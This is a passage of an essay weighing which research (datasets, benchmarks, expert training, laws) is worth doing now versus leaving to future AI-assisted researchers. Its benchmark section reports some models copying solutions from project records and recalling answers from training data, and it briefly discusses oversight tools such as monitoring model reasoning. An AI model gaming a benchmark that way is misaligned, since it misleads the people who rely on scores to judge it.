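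Knowing how often later theorems relied on a result didn't improve the predictions of mathematicians' choices. Those choices were therefore largely predictable before anyone had used the result, which weakens the objection that nobody can judge such work early. The language model was fairly small and dated from 2024, so newer systems may do better.

But Gangloff's programs chose among theorems that people had already thought worth adding to a library. A machine that generates conjectures will produce far more worthless ones, and the programs may not be as good at rejecting those. For the contributors' main results, most of the useful information came from the proof, which a researcher choosing an open problem doesn't have. Imitating what mathematicians already like would not necessarily help a system recognise a new concept they don't yet appreciate.

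A researcher who mostly writes natural follow-up questions may soon have little advantage over an AI system that can produce hundreds of them. She has more reason to work now on a definition that people could use to check many later answers, especially if she can test on a few cases whether it separates good answers from bad ones.

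## Datasets, measurements and benchmarks

A researcher can put off an analysis and do it later, usually with better tools, but somebody has to measure the conditions of 2026 in 2026. The interviews with inspectors in the licensing example are one such measurement.

The value of measuring something now depends on whether it will change. The shape of a common protein will be the same in 2036, so people can wait for cheaper instruments. If the cost of a measurement halves every two years, a laboratory that waits four years gets four times as many measurements for its money. Waiting doesn't help if the subject is changing. A survey of how officials assess AI systems today would give a baseline for judging later changes, which a better survey in 2030 couldn't provide. Weather stations likewise have to record air pressure at the time, because it can't be measured afterward.

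Slow processes cause a different difficulty. Suppose a study follows people for Y years and then needs A years of analysis at today's speed. If it starts after a delay of t years and AI makes the analysis s times faster, it ends after

t + Y + A/s.

However large s becomes, each year of delay still postpones the finish by almost a full year. The researcher whose tools doubled in speed every year could wait 1.79 years and finish only 0.63 years later than by starting immediately, but a twenty-year study of ageing with the same delay would end about 1.79 years late.

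| Measurement | If people wait until 2031 | What better tools would change |
|---|---|---|
| The shape of a common protein | They can still take it | Each structure costs less |
| Changes in a person's blood between the ages of 40 and 60 | They can still start, but they finish five years later | Laboratories can test stored samples more thoroughly |
| How programmers work without AI help in 2026 | They have missed it | People can analyse any surviving records better |
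| How well a particular AI model does on a test | They can take it only if the model still exists | Tests and marking improve |

In some projects, only one part has to be done now and the rest can wait. For example, researchers who need blood samples from 2026 have to collect them that year, but they can freeze the samples and analyze them in 2036, when laboratories may be able to detect things that nobody can detect today.

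### Fifty years of protein structures

Protein structures are data that people could have collected later, but they are also the best example of old data making AI more productive.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence fairly cheaply, but to find its shape they need an experiment, such as growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, or imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope (cryo-EM). Since 1971 they have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In 2021 it held just over 180,000 structures of more than 55,000 different proteins, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, while the main sequence archive held almost 220 million sequences. Roughly one sequence in 4,000 therefore had a measured shape.

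Researchers had also long tried to compute a protein's shape from its sequence. They typically tested their methods on published structures, and *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that even careful researchers risked biasing their predictions towards answers they already knew. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994, avoids this problem. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have determined but not yet released. Competing groups predict the shapes from the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes.

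In 2018 the AI company DeepMind entered a program named AlphaFold in CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction, and did better than every other group. AlphaFold had learned from 29,427 structures in the Protein Data Bank, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. It made accurate predictions for 24 of the 43 protein regions that had no relative with a known structure. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that on 96 blind tests in 2020, the predictions of its successor, AlphaFold2, typically differed from the measured positions of a protein's backbone atoms by about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the distance between two neighbouring carbon atoms. DeepMind and its partners first published about 360,000 predicted structures. By late 2023 they had predictions for over 214 million sequences, according to *AlphaFold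 Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023). That is nearly 4,000 for every protein that had a measured structure in 2021.

AlphaFold overtook several earlier ways of predicting the shape of a single protein. Some groups started from the known structure of a related protein. Others assembled a shape from short fragments, using approximate physics to choose between candidates. Still others looked for pairs of positions that change together in evolution, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold still uses this last idea, but few groups now rely on it alone. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the large majority of methods at the 2024 CASP contest included some version of AlphaFold. For much of CASP's history, groups whose members adjusted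 predictions by hand beat fully automatic programs, but in 2024 an automatic program did best on single proteins.

Experimental work has continued. Fifty-six experimental groups supplied 101 structures for the 2024 contest, about half from X-ray crystallography and half from cryo-EM. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the predictions for most single proteins agree with the measurements as closely as experimental error allows. In three cases, an assessor could use predictions to suggest corrections to the measured structure. But experiments are still more accurate for groups of proteins that bind together, and predictions are often poor for molecules that switch between several shapes.

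Predictions for RNA, a molecule related to DNA, are much worse. The 2024 contest had 42 RNA targets, and almost every prediction was poor unless a related structure was available to copy. The best AI methods did no better than traditional ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the more likely reason is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, though RNA may instead be harder to predict because its parts interact differently. If the shortage of structures is the reason, the same AI techniques succeeded only where biologists had already taken many measurements. That is good evidence against the premise that later capacity won't depend on what people do now.

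Not every measurement was necessarily worth making early. A laboratory that spent two years on a protein structure in 2015 may have found something that AlphaFold could predict in minutes five years later. Its contribution to the training data was tiny, although the archive as a whole was indispensable. Häggström noticed the same mismatch between single papers and whole fields, and it makes the value of one more structure hard to estimate. The archive is also unrepresentative, because few datasets have turned out to be so useful to AI. It probably helped that the structures were public and that scientists had a clear question for a program to answer.

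### Waiting for people to age

Biologists could have worked faster on protein structures with more money and better machines. Ageing researchers can't speed up their subject in this way. Mindplex (2024) describes two competing strategies for dealing with ageing: concentrate on AI first, or develop biological therapies now. Someone who prefers the first might think human research on ageing can wait.

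A commenter who disagreed with Vladimir_Nesov's post about long-horizon research wrote that most ageing research consists of collecting data about very slow processes. The commenter argued that more longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time, would make it easier for AI to take over the research. One of the people behind Rejuve, an app that collects health data, made a similar argument in an interview with the Lifespan Research Institute. The interviewee thought human-level AI might be only two to four years away, but that even a slightly superhuman system would need data, which would take time to gather.

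The shortage may be worst for younger people. Haya bint Khaled bin Bandar Al Saud of the Hevolution Foundation, which focuses on the science of ageing, told Fortune (2025) that doctors usually screen people when they are older, although ageing starts very early in life. The geneticist Michael Snyder has reported two periods of pronounced age-related change, one in people's forties and one in their sixties, according to Lifespan Research Institute's *Michael Snyder*. Following one person through both takes about twenty years. Researchers can compare people in their forties and sixties today, but the two groups grew up with different food, medicine and pollution, so some of the differences between them may not be due to age.

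If AI systems able to run ageing research arrive in 2032 and researchers recruit volunteers in 2026, the systems will start with six years of data on each person. Six years is too short to follow anyone from 40 to 60, but it could show which blood changes precede illness in people who joined at 65. If the research needs twenty years of data, the dataset will be complete in 2046, six years sooner than if recruitment had waited for the AI systems.

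The value of the six years of data depends on whether AI-assisted successors need long studies of people at all. They might find a treatment through experiments on cells and short-lived animals, then test it in patients who are already old. In that case the data would make little difference. Rejuve and Hevolution also have an interest in persuading people that data collection is urgent. But skipping a study that turns out to be needed would be a worse mistake than running an unnecessary one, which wastes some money, because the six years of missing data could not be collected later.

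### AI help at the laboratory bench

Much data collection is also physical work, and AI may speed this up less than it speeds up reading or programming. The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added partway through.

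The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks. Three of them (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) made up the core sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed that sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people less likely to succeed.

AI seems to have helped somewhat with individual steps. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also requested its first materials earlier, but it chose the right ones no more often, because the models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching someone do it.

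Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times was plausible. This isn't directly comparable with the much larger 24-fold uplift that the otto-SR medical reviews might have had even after months of checking, because that figure concerns how much labour experts save rather than how often beginners succeed. An experienced biologist would spot more of the models' mistakes than a beginner would.

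The trial is also weak evidence about present systems. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology-specific tools make fewer errors with DNA sequences, and general models have improved a great deal since 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable randomised trial with 2026 models. A repeat would show whether better advice has started to help at the bench, or whether dexterity and the time cells take to grow now limit progress.

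However, repeating a study later can't fully replace the original. To create a group without AI, Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, and four people in that group still reported occasionally using AI to study. As AI becomes part of more software and education, it will be harder to find out what beginners can do without it.

### How quickly benchmarks wear out

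AI systems can become too capable for a benchmark to measure their progress. CASP, which tests protein structure prediction, had run for 26 years when AlphaFold2 largely solved its original problem. Some recent AI benchmarks have stayed useful for less than two years.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, gained a fourth and hardest tier in July 2025. Mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, typically spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. The best score at launch was about 5 per cent, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from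 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

The scores in between rose quickly but less abruptly. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 of the 48 unpublished problems, or 31 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent. Epoch AI later changed the test. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The following month Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

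Nearly two-fifths of the original tier was faulty. If each fault made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 62 per cent. On the corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83 per cent and Claude Fable 5 90.2 per cent. Some of the jump from 38 per cent must come from the corrections, but the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months is far too large to be explained by the corrections alone.

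OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems in the original set, along with their solutions. This could have given its models an unfair advantage, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign of one. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, stopped being useful for a different reason. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a set of 500 real software faults for AI systems to repair. Experts had chosen them from 1,699 candidates, with three people checking each one. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had audited 138 problems that one of its models failed to solve reliably, and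 found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. One problem's test accepted only solutions containing a function with a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned.

That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the set. If nobody could solve them legitimately, the highest fair score was about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. Further gains would have been hard to interpret anyway, because every model OpenAI tested could recall parts of some problems or their solutions from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a detail, recalled from the software's release notes, that the test required but the instructions left out.

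OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and its more cautious count, made with AI agents and a human reviewer, is 27.4 per cent. Even on the lower figure, the best model must have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least 7.7 per cent of the total, which is possible because some tests are too weak to detect an incomplete repair. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

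A benchmark that lasts only 14 months can be worth building, even if AI may later build a better one, when people have to make decisions during those months. OpenAI uses benchmark scores when it decides whether a model is safe to release, and a better test in 2028 can't inform a release in 2026. Later AI systems can also help to repair an old benchmark, as they did for FrontierMath, because the questions are still there to check. A biologist who finds out in 2030 that her thermometer was faulty in 2026 usually can't repair her data in the same way.

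CASP's organisers ask for unreleased structures for each contest, so a program can't have seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified had a fixed set of public problems, and became less reliable as more models learned from them. The Erdős benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom uses problems that nobody had solved, so there were no answers to leak, but each problem is a useful test only until someone publishes a solution. A benchmark built now may therefore last longer if its builders arrange a steady supply of new problems than if they perfect one collection, but systems may still master the whole subject, as they did with single proteins.

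### Whether AI could replace the missing measurements

The main objection to collecting data now is that AI may also make data easy to replace. For many proteins, a biologist who needs an approximate shape can already look up an AlphaFold prediction instead of spending months on an experiment. Robots could run laboratories day and night, and cheap sensors could collect far more data than today's researchers do. Snyder hopes that wearable devices will supply the long-term health data that AI models need. If people in 2035 can record more in a month than their predecessors did in ten years, much of today's fieldwork may look wasteful.

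This is a good reason to defer measurements of things that stay the same, unless somebody needs the results sooner. It may also apply to data that AI systems can generate themselves. They can practise mathematics on problems they invent, because a computer can check the answers. This is harder in biology, where a million artificial patient records generated from a model of ageing will reproduce the model's assumptions, including the mistaken ones.

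Simulation would help more if it could start from physics alone. In the discussion of the EA Forum post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, one participant argued that biology has no first principles that would allow this, and that its processes range from femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) to decades. Another answered that a superintelligence with enormously more computing power could simulate individual atoms and work up from there.

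A human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, and twenty years contain about 6 × 10²³ femtoseconds. A computer that updated a billion billion atoms every second would take about two trillion years to simulate twenty years of one cell's life in one-femtosecond steps. A clever system would surely find shortcuts, such as treating a whole protein as a single object. But it would have to compare its simulation with measurements of real cells to find out which details it could safely ignore.

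Short experiments might replace long ones. If a blood test at 45 reliably predicted health at 65, researchers could try a treatment and see within months whether the test result improved. To find such a test, they need people who gave blood at 45 and have since turned 65. Robots can't shorten that 20-year wait, but researchers can avoid it by using stored samples. An AI system looking for the test in 2032 could start at once if somebody had frozen the right blood in 2012.

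## Trained people and expert judgement

The five people who spend a year on the licensing report also learn a lot about licensing. After AI-assisted analysts have replaced the report, they will still know which questions inspectors avoid, which foreign laws failed, and what a plausible but wrong answer looks like. How useful that knowledge is by then depends on how human and AI research combine.

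### Adding and multiplying

Gietelink Oldenziel, who works on AI alignment, compares two simple models in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. He sometimes hears that most of the relevant AI safety work will happen at "crunch time", when AI systems are powerful and little time remains, so present research is marginal. He suspects that people who say this are short of ideas, but admits that their reasoning has some logic.

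He thinks the remark relies on an additive model, in which solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and humans do some of it and AI systems do more until the total is large enough. In his view, many people who campaign for a pause in AI development tacitly assume something similar. Most of them would admit that a pause can't last for ever, so unless they hope for a very long one, they must expect research to go faster later.

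In the multiplicative model, humans become managers of AI systems that work like graduate students. Progress then depends on how well people can direct the systems and judge their results, and those who understand a subject better get more out of the same AI.

Gietelink Oldenziel describes the models only in words. If H stands for the human contribution and A for the AI contribution, the simplest formulas are

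additive model: total = H + A

multiplicative model: total = H × A.

Suppose H is 1 and A is 99. In the additive model, doubling H raises the total from 100 to 101, a gain of 1 per cent. In the multiplicative model, it raises the total from 99 to 198, a gain of 100 per cent. However, H is an amount of research in the additive model, in the same units as A, while in the multiplicative model it measures how well people understand the subject.

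Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that in the multiplicative model, what researchers learn today will be worth ten times as much at crunch time. He doesn't explain the figure, and he calls both models highly simplified.

The multiplicative model substantially changes Ord's calculation. For his fraction, (1 − p) + p/k, he assumes that present and later work add together and that returns are logarithmic. If the two kinds of work multiply instead, the logarithm of H × A is log H + log A, so a given improvement in H adds the same benefit however large A becomes. Work that improves people's understanding then keeps all its value, however likely or large the later help is. This applies to what people learned by writing the licensing report, not to the report itself, and only if they are still in a position to use it.

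One commenter asked whether people should therefore see safety research more as a way to train researchers than as a source of findings. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that this was a valid reading but not what he had meant, and that both functions seemed important to him.

Another commenter suggested that AI also multiplies negative competence. In the formula, if H is negative, a larger A makes the total worse. The commenter found a language model useful only when asking about something they almost knew already, because it typically gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one.

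### Supervisors or better checking tools

A third commenter agreed that people's ability to oversee AI research could be the bottleneck but disagreed about how to prepare. Someone who wants AI systems to solve a particular problem could study it now, so that she can later supervise them as a professor supervises graduate students. Or she could work on scalable oversight, which means methods for checking AI systems whose work people can't easily check unaided. The commenter's examples included monitoring a model's reasoning, formal verification and debates between AI systems. Such tools would let people use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe. The commenter expected the tools to help more than subject training, because a shortage of such supervisors wouldn't hold up research for long and because the tools would benefit everyone's research.

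The last point is a good one even if the multiplicative model is right. Suppose 100 people each supervise AI research on a different problem, with equally good results. If one of them doubles her understanding, the total rises by 1 per cent. If a checking tool lets all of them safely use systems that are 10 per cent more productive, it rises by 10 per cent.

Gietelink Oldenziel replied that "the same risk of catastrophe" has no clear meaning. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI leads to disaster range from 99 per cent to 0.0001 per cent, and he thought only fundamental research, the commenter's first option, could produce a meaningful figure. The commenter answered that a company needs a much narrower estimate, the chance that a particular model, used in a particular way after extensive testing, will cause a particular catastrophe, and that experts should differ less about that. Gietelink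 Oldenziel said that nobody could quantify those chances scientifically either. The commenter then suggested that a company could do without a number and treat two plans as equally risky if its safety team was equally worried by both.

People can compare two risks without measuring either, but the quality of the comparison depends on how well the safety team understands the systems. A team that doesn't understand them could be equally relaxed about a safe plan and a dangerous one. Checking tools may therefore reduce the need for a human expert on every research problem without removing the need for people who understand the dangers.

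### What a trained person carries

Experts are useful for several different reasons, and AI is unlikely to replace all of them at the same speed.

Technical skill is becoming cheap before other skills, as Africa predicted. He suggests considering research-team roles for managers and others who have thought hard about how to organise people. Jurkovic, commenting on Vladimir_Nesov's post, suggests delaying engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap compared with other work.

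Technical skill may still matter as a way to learn judgement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average weren't significantly more efficient. A researcher who never learns to run an experiment may find it harder to notice when an AI system has run one badly.

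The ability to judge results should stay scarce for longer, and the best reason to expect this is that judgement is hard to score. Africa also predicted a delay, but much of his evidence was only that AI companies that expected to automate experiments hadn't claimed they could automate the choice of what to study. He also allowed that research taste might come from reasoning and search, in which case AI systems could acquire it suddenly.

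Credibility with decision-makers takes time to earn, and AI can't shorten that time much. Jurkovic thinks there may be a period when AI agents are very good at carrying out research but poor at managing it. AI companies would then be eager to hire human experts to oversee large numbers of agents, and people without recognisable credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get the jobs. He also thinks engineering-heavy work may be worth doing early after all if it makes a researcher's ability easy for others to see. Wentworth, who expects people outside the companies to have nearly the best models anyway, would put the effort into learning to use AI researchers productively.

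Jurkovic's period could be short. If agents manage research well by 2030, someone who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will graduate too late to supervise them. Outside the companies, credibility may stay useful for longer. A minister who has trusted a former inspector for ten years may still call her even when an AI system could give a better answer, though the minister's successor may not.

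Commitment to a goal is the hardest of these to replace, because people have no reliable way to check what an AI system is committed to. An expert who cares whether a licensing law prevents accidents will recheck a convenient result and may refuse to approve a bad one. Until people can verify that an AI system would do the same, they will need some humans who do, and nobody can say when such verification will be possible. But human commitment can weaken meanwhile. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that human researchers "are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models.

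### When AI output outgrows human attention

Software companies already have to supervise large amounts of AI work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A merged pull request is a set of code changes that a developer has submitted and colleagues have approved.

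By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. Some of that increase came from changes across the whole company. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI raised output 1.46-fold, although developers had chosen when to start using it. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

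The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The number with a human comment still grew by about two-thirds, mostly because there were more reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

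The quality measures hardly changed. Reviewers accepted 91 per cent of pull requests at the start and 85 per cent at the end, and developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary, or the AI reviewers were good enough. But laxer reviewers would also accept more bad code, and He and colleagues say that their measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limits on spending.

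The study is good evidence that people can produce more with AI without being able to read more. It is weaker evidence about research quality. Bad code often crashes or fails a test, and then somebody undoes it, whereas a mistaken conclusion in a policy report may go unnoticed for years.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined how much of the extra work reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, developers recorded 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, so each release took about twice as many commits as before. The researchers also checked four large app marketplaces.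 The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't risen in any.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks in the later stages, such as review. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. It is infinite in the additive model and 1 in the multiplicative model, so software development seems to depend on people even more than the multiplicative model implies. If human and AI contributions have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

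total = (½H^(−3) + ½A^(−3))^(−1/3).

The three formulas give very different results when H is 1 and A is 99:

| Model | Total at first | If H doubles | If A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100 | 101 | 199 |
| Multiplicative | 99 | 198 | 198 |
| Elasticity of 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.52 | 1.26 |

In the last row, people have become the bottleneck, and more AI adds almost nothing. If H and A both start at 1, the total also starts at 1 and can't rise above 1.26, however large A becomes. This counts against two premises of the argument about successors, because here later capacity depends heavily on how capable people are, and useful research grows much less than AI output.

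The estimate may not apply to research, and its authors warn that it may not extend beyond software. It also assumes that their model correctly explains why the gains shrink. The data would look the same if some developers were using AI to write code they never meant to release. The bottleneck could also loosen if AI systems became reliable enough to need less human review.

Using AI may also reduce H. If A grows tenfold while people's understanding halves, their product grows only fivefold. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, concludes, "I have no idea what I've been up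 to anymore".

They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If the team can't, the company has to hold back any release that depends on the work until somebody understands it. Auditors could check a random sample. If teams failed to understand a quarter of their work, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one case. If they failed to understand 5 per cent, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. No AI company is known to run such audits, so nobody can yet say how much understanding they would preserve or how much they would slow research.

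### Fewer people are starting out

Many employers seem to be hiring fewer newcomers, although they should want to train more if trained judgement becomes more valuable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses United States payroll records up to June 2026 to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI with people the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment in the most exposed group was about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap seems to come mainly from reduced hiring, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

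Young people lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced people rose in those that depend on knowledge from practice and mentoring. This fits the idea that AI makes technical skill easy to obtain before it does the same for judgement. It is also a problem for employers, because people usually get experience by doing the junior work that AI is taking over.

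Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Other economists have offered different explanations, including economists at Google, who blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared, according to Fortune (2026).

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute the fall in the junior share of new hires to remote work. They use 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four countries between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. When they tested each explanation alone, exposure to AI and to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share. When they tested both together, the effect of remote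 work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

The timing partly supports them. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in the newsletter Forked Lightning, notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The mechanism is also plausible, because beginners learn from the people around them. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel et al. in which engineers who worked near their colleagues received 18.3 per cent more feedback, and younger engineers benefited most.

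Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work and interest rates, and that it kept widening well after rates peaked. The two groups also study different measures and periods, one the junior share of hiring up to 2025 and the other the employment of young people up to mid-2026. Remote work could explain much of the early decline, and AI could explain more of the recent one.

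The best response depends on the cause. If remote work is the main cause, managers can learn to train people who work from home, as Lambert and Schindler expect them to. If AI is the main cause, employers save money by not training beginners, even if they later run short of people who can check AI work. None of these studies specifically covers AI safety or policy, where funders can choose to pay for training that a company wouldn't.

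### Whether training pays off in time

Lambert and Schindler treat a junior hire as an investment. A beginner produces less and takes up part of a senior colleague's time, so much of the benefit of hiring her comes later, if she becomes senior and stays. The AI transition may end that benefit early.

Suppose training a researcher takes three years, and each year takes up half a year of an experienced researcher's work. After that she does as much as an experienced researcher. Her training uses one and a half years of work, so it gives a net gain only if her skills stay useful for more than four and a half years from the start. Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar guess that strategic research capacity will take five years to grow a hundredfold, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. If her skills lose their value at that point, training her gives a net gain of half a year of work at five years,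 a loss of nine months at 1.5 years, and a gain of ten and a half years at 15 years. Because the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain, training her can be worthwhile even for a funder who thinks the transition will probably come too soon.

Shorter training is safer because the newcomer can make up sooner for the experienced work it uses. At the same yearly rate, a six-month fellowship uses three months of experienced work. If the newcomer then does half as much as an experienced researcher, she has made up for it within a year of starting the fellowship. But she may learn a technique in six months without learning which results to distrust. Short timelines also leave her less time to recruit others, and Ord's case for growth depends on that recruitment.

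Under the multiplicative model, a researcher makes up for what was given up to train her sooner. If trained judgement becomes ten times as valuable once AI systems do most of the research, as Gietelink Oldenziel suggests, the researcher who trained for three years does so in about eight weeks of such work. Her supervisors' time becomes more valuable too, so less is given up if she is trained before then.

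Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made a similar argument to AI researchers in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In his view, people who expect AI to replace them may try to get rich before their skills become irrelevant. If AI instead amplifies what skilled people can do, those who chased money will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to build skills. Narayanan spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways of working, and he tries to master a task himself before using AI for it.

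He expects the amplifying future, partly because he thinks coding and debugging were only about a third of software engineers' work. Even if AI did that third instantly, engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast. He expects researchers to spend less time building systems and more time evaluating them, which he thinks is very hard to automate. His claim about evaluation is less secure, because the AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used could already find many of the faults in a bad paper.

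Narayanan also gives a reason for keeping people in research that would apply even if AI were better at it. He opposes automating peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers, because he thinks it would hand control of the direction of research to AI systems. He and his co-authors also argue that human understanding is central to the purposes of science. A commenter on the talk objected that Narayanan recommends taste and judgement without explaining how to cultivate them.

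The argument about control is persuasive for questions such as what a licensing law should permit, where people have to live with the answer and may want to know the reasons. It is less persuasive for a drug that works, since most patients would take it even if nobody understood how it worked. Narayanan expects new specialists who work out what people can learn from AI solutions. Mathematicians could already use such specialists to help with the OpenAI manuscripts that even experts in the field can't follow.

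## Laws, precedents and agreements

AI will probably speed up the design of laws far more than their adoption. Analysts with good AI systems may soon be able to draft a licensing bill for powerful AI, compare it with forty foreign laws and rewrite it for a new coalition in an afternoon. But only a parliament can pass the bill, and the majority it needs may exist for only a few months.

For example, the European Union postponed some of the duties in its AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence. The most important change was two new dates, which would take a minute to type. The European Commission proposed the package in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, only days before the original deadline, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The process took eight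 months even though everyone involved was working against a deadline. The dates alone might have gone through faster, since the negotiators also argued over other changes.

Suppose a licensing law takes 12 months to draft and another 30 to negotiate and pass. If AI makes the drafting 100 times faster, the total falls from 42 months to just over 30, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. AI may also shorten the other 30 months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine AI "brokers" that find bargains people would otherwise miss, and better ways to verify that the parties keep them. These tools could speed up a negotiation, but they wouldn't bring forward an election or make voters trust a law they had just heard of.

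AI-assisted successors will probably write better versions of most of today's drafts, but they may not be able to get an agreement that people could have reached today.

### Reasons to act before better help arrives

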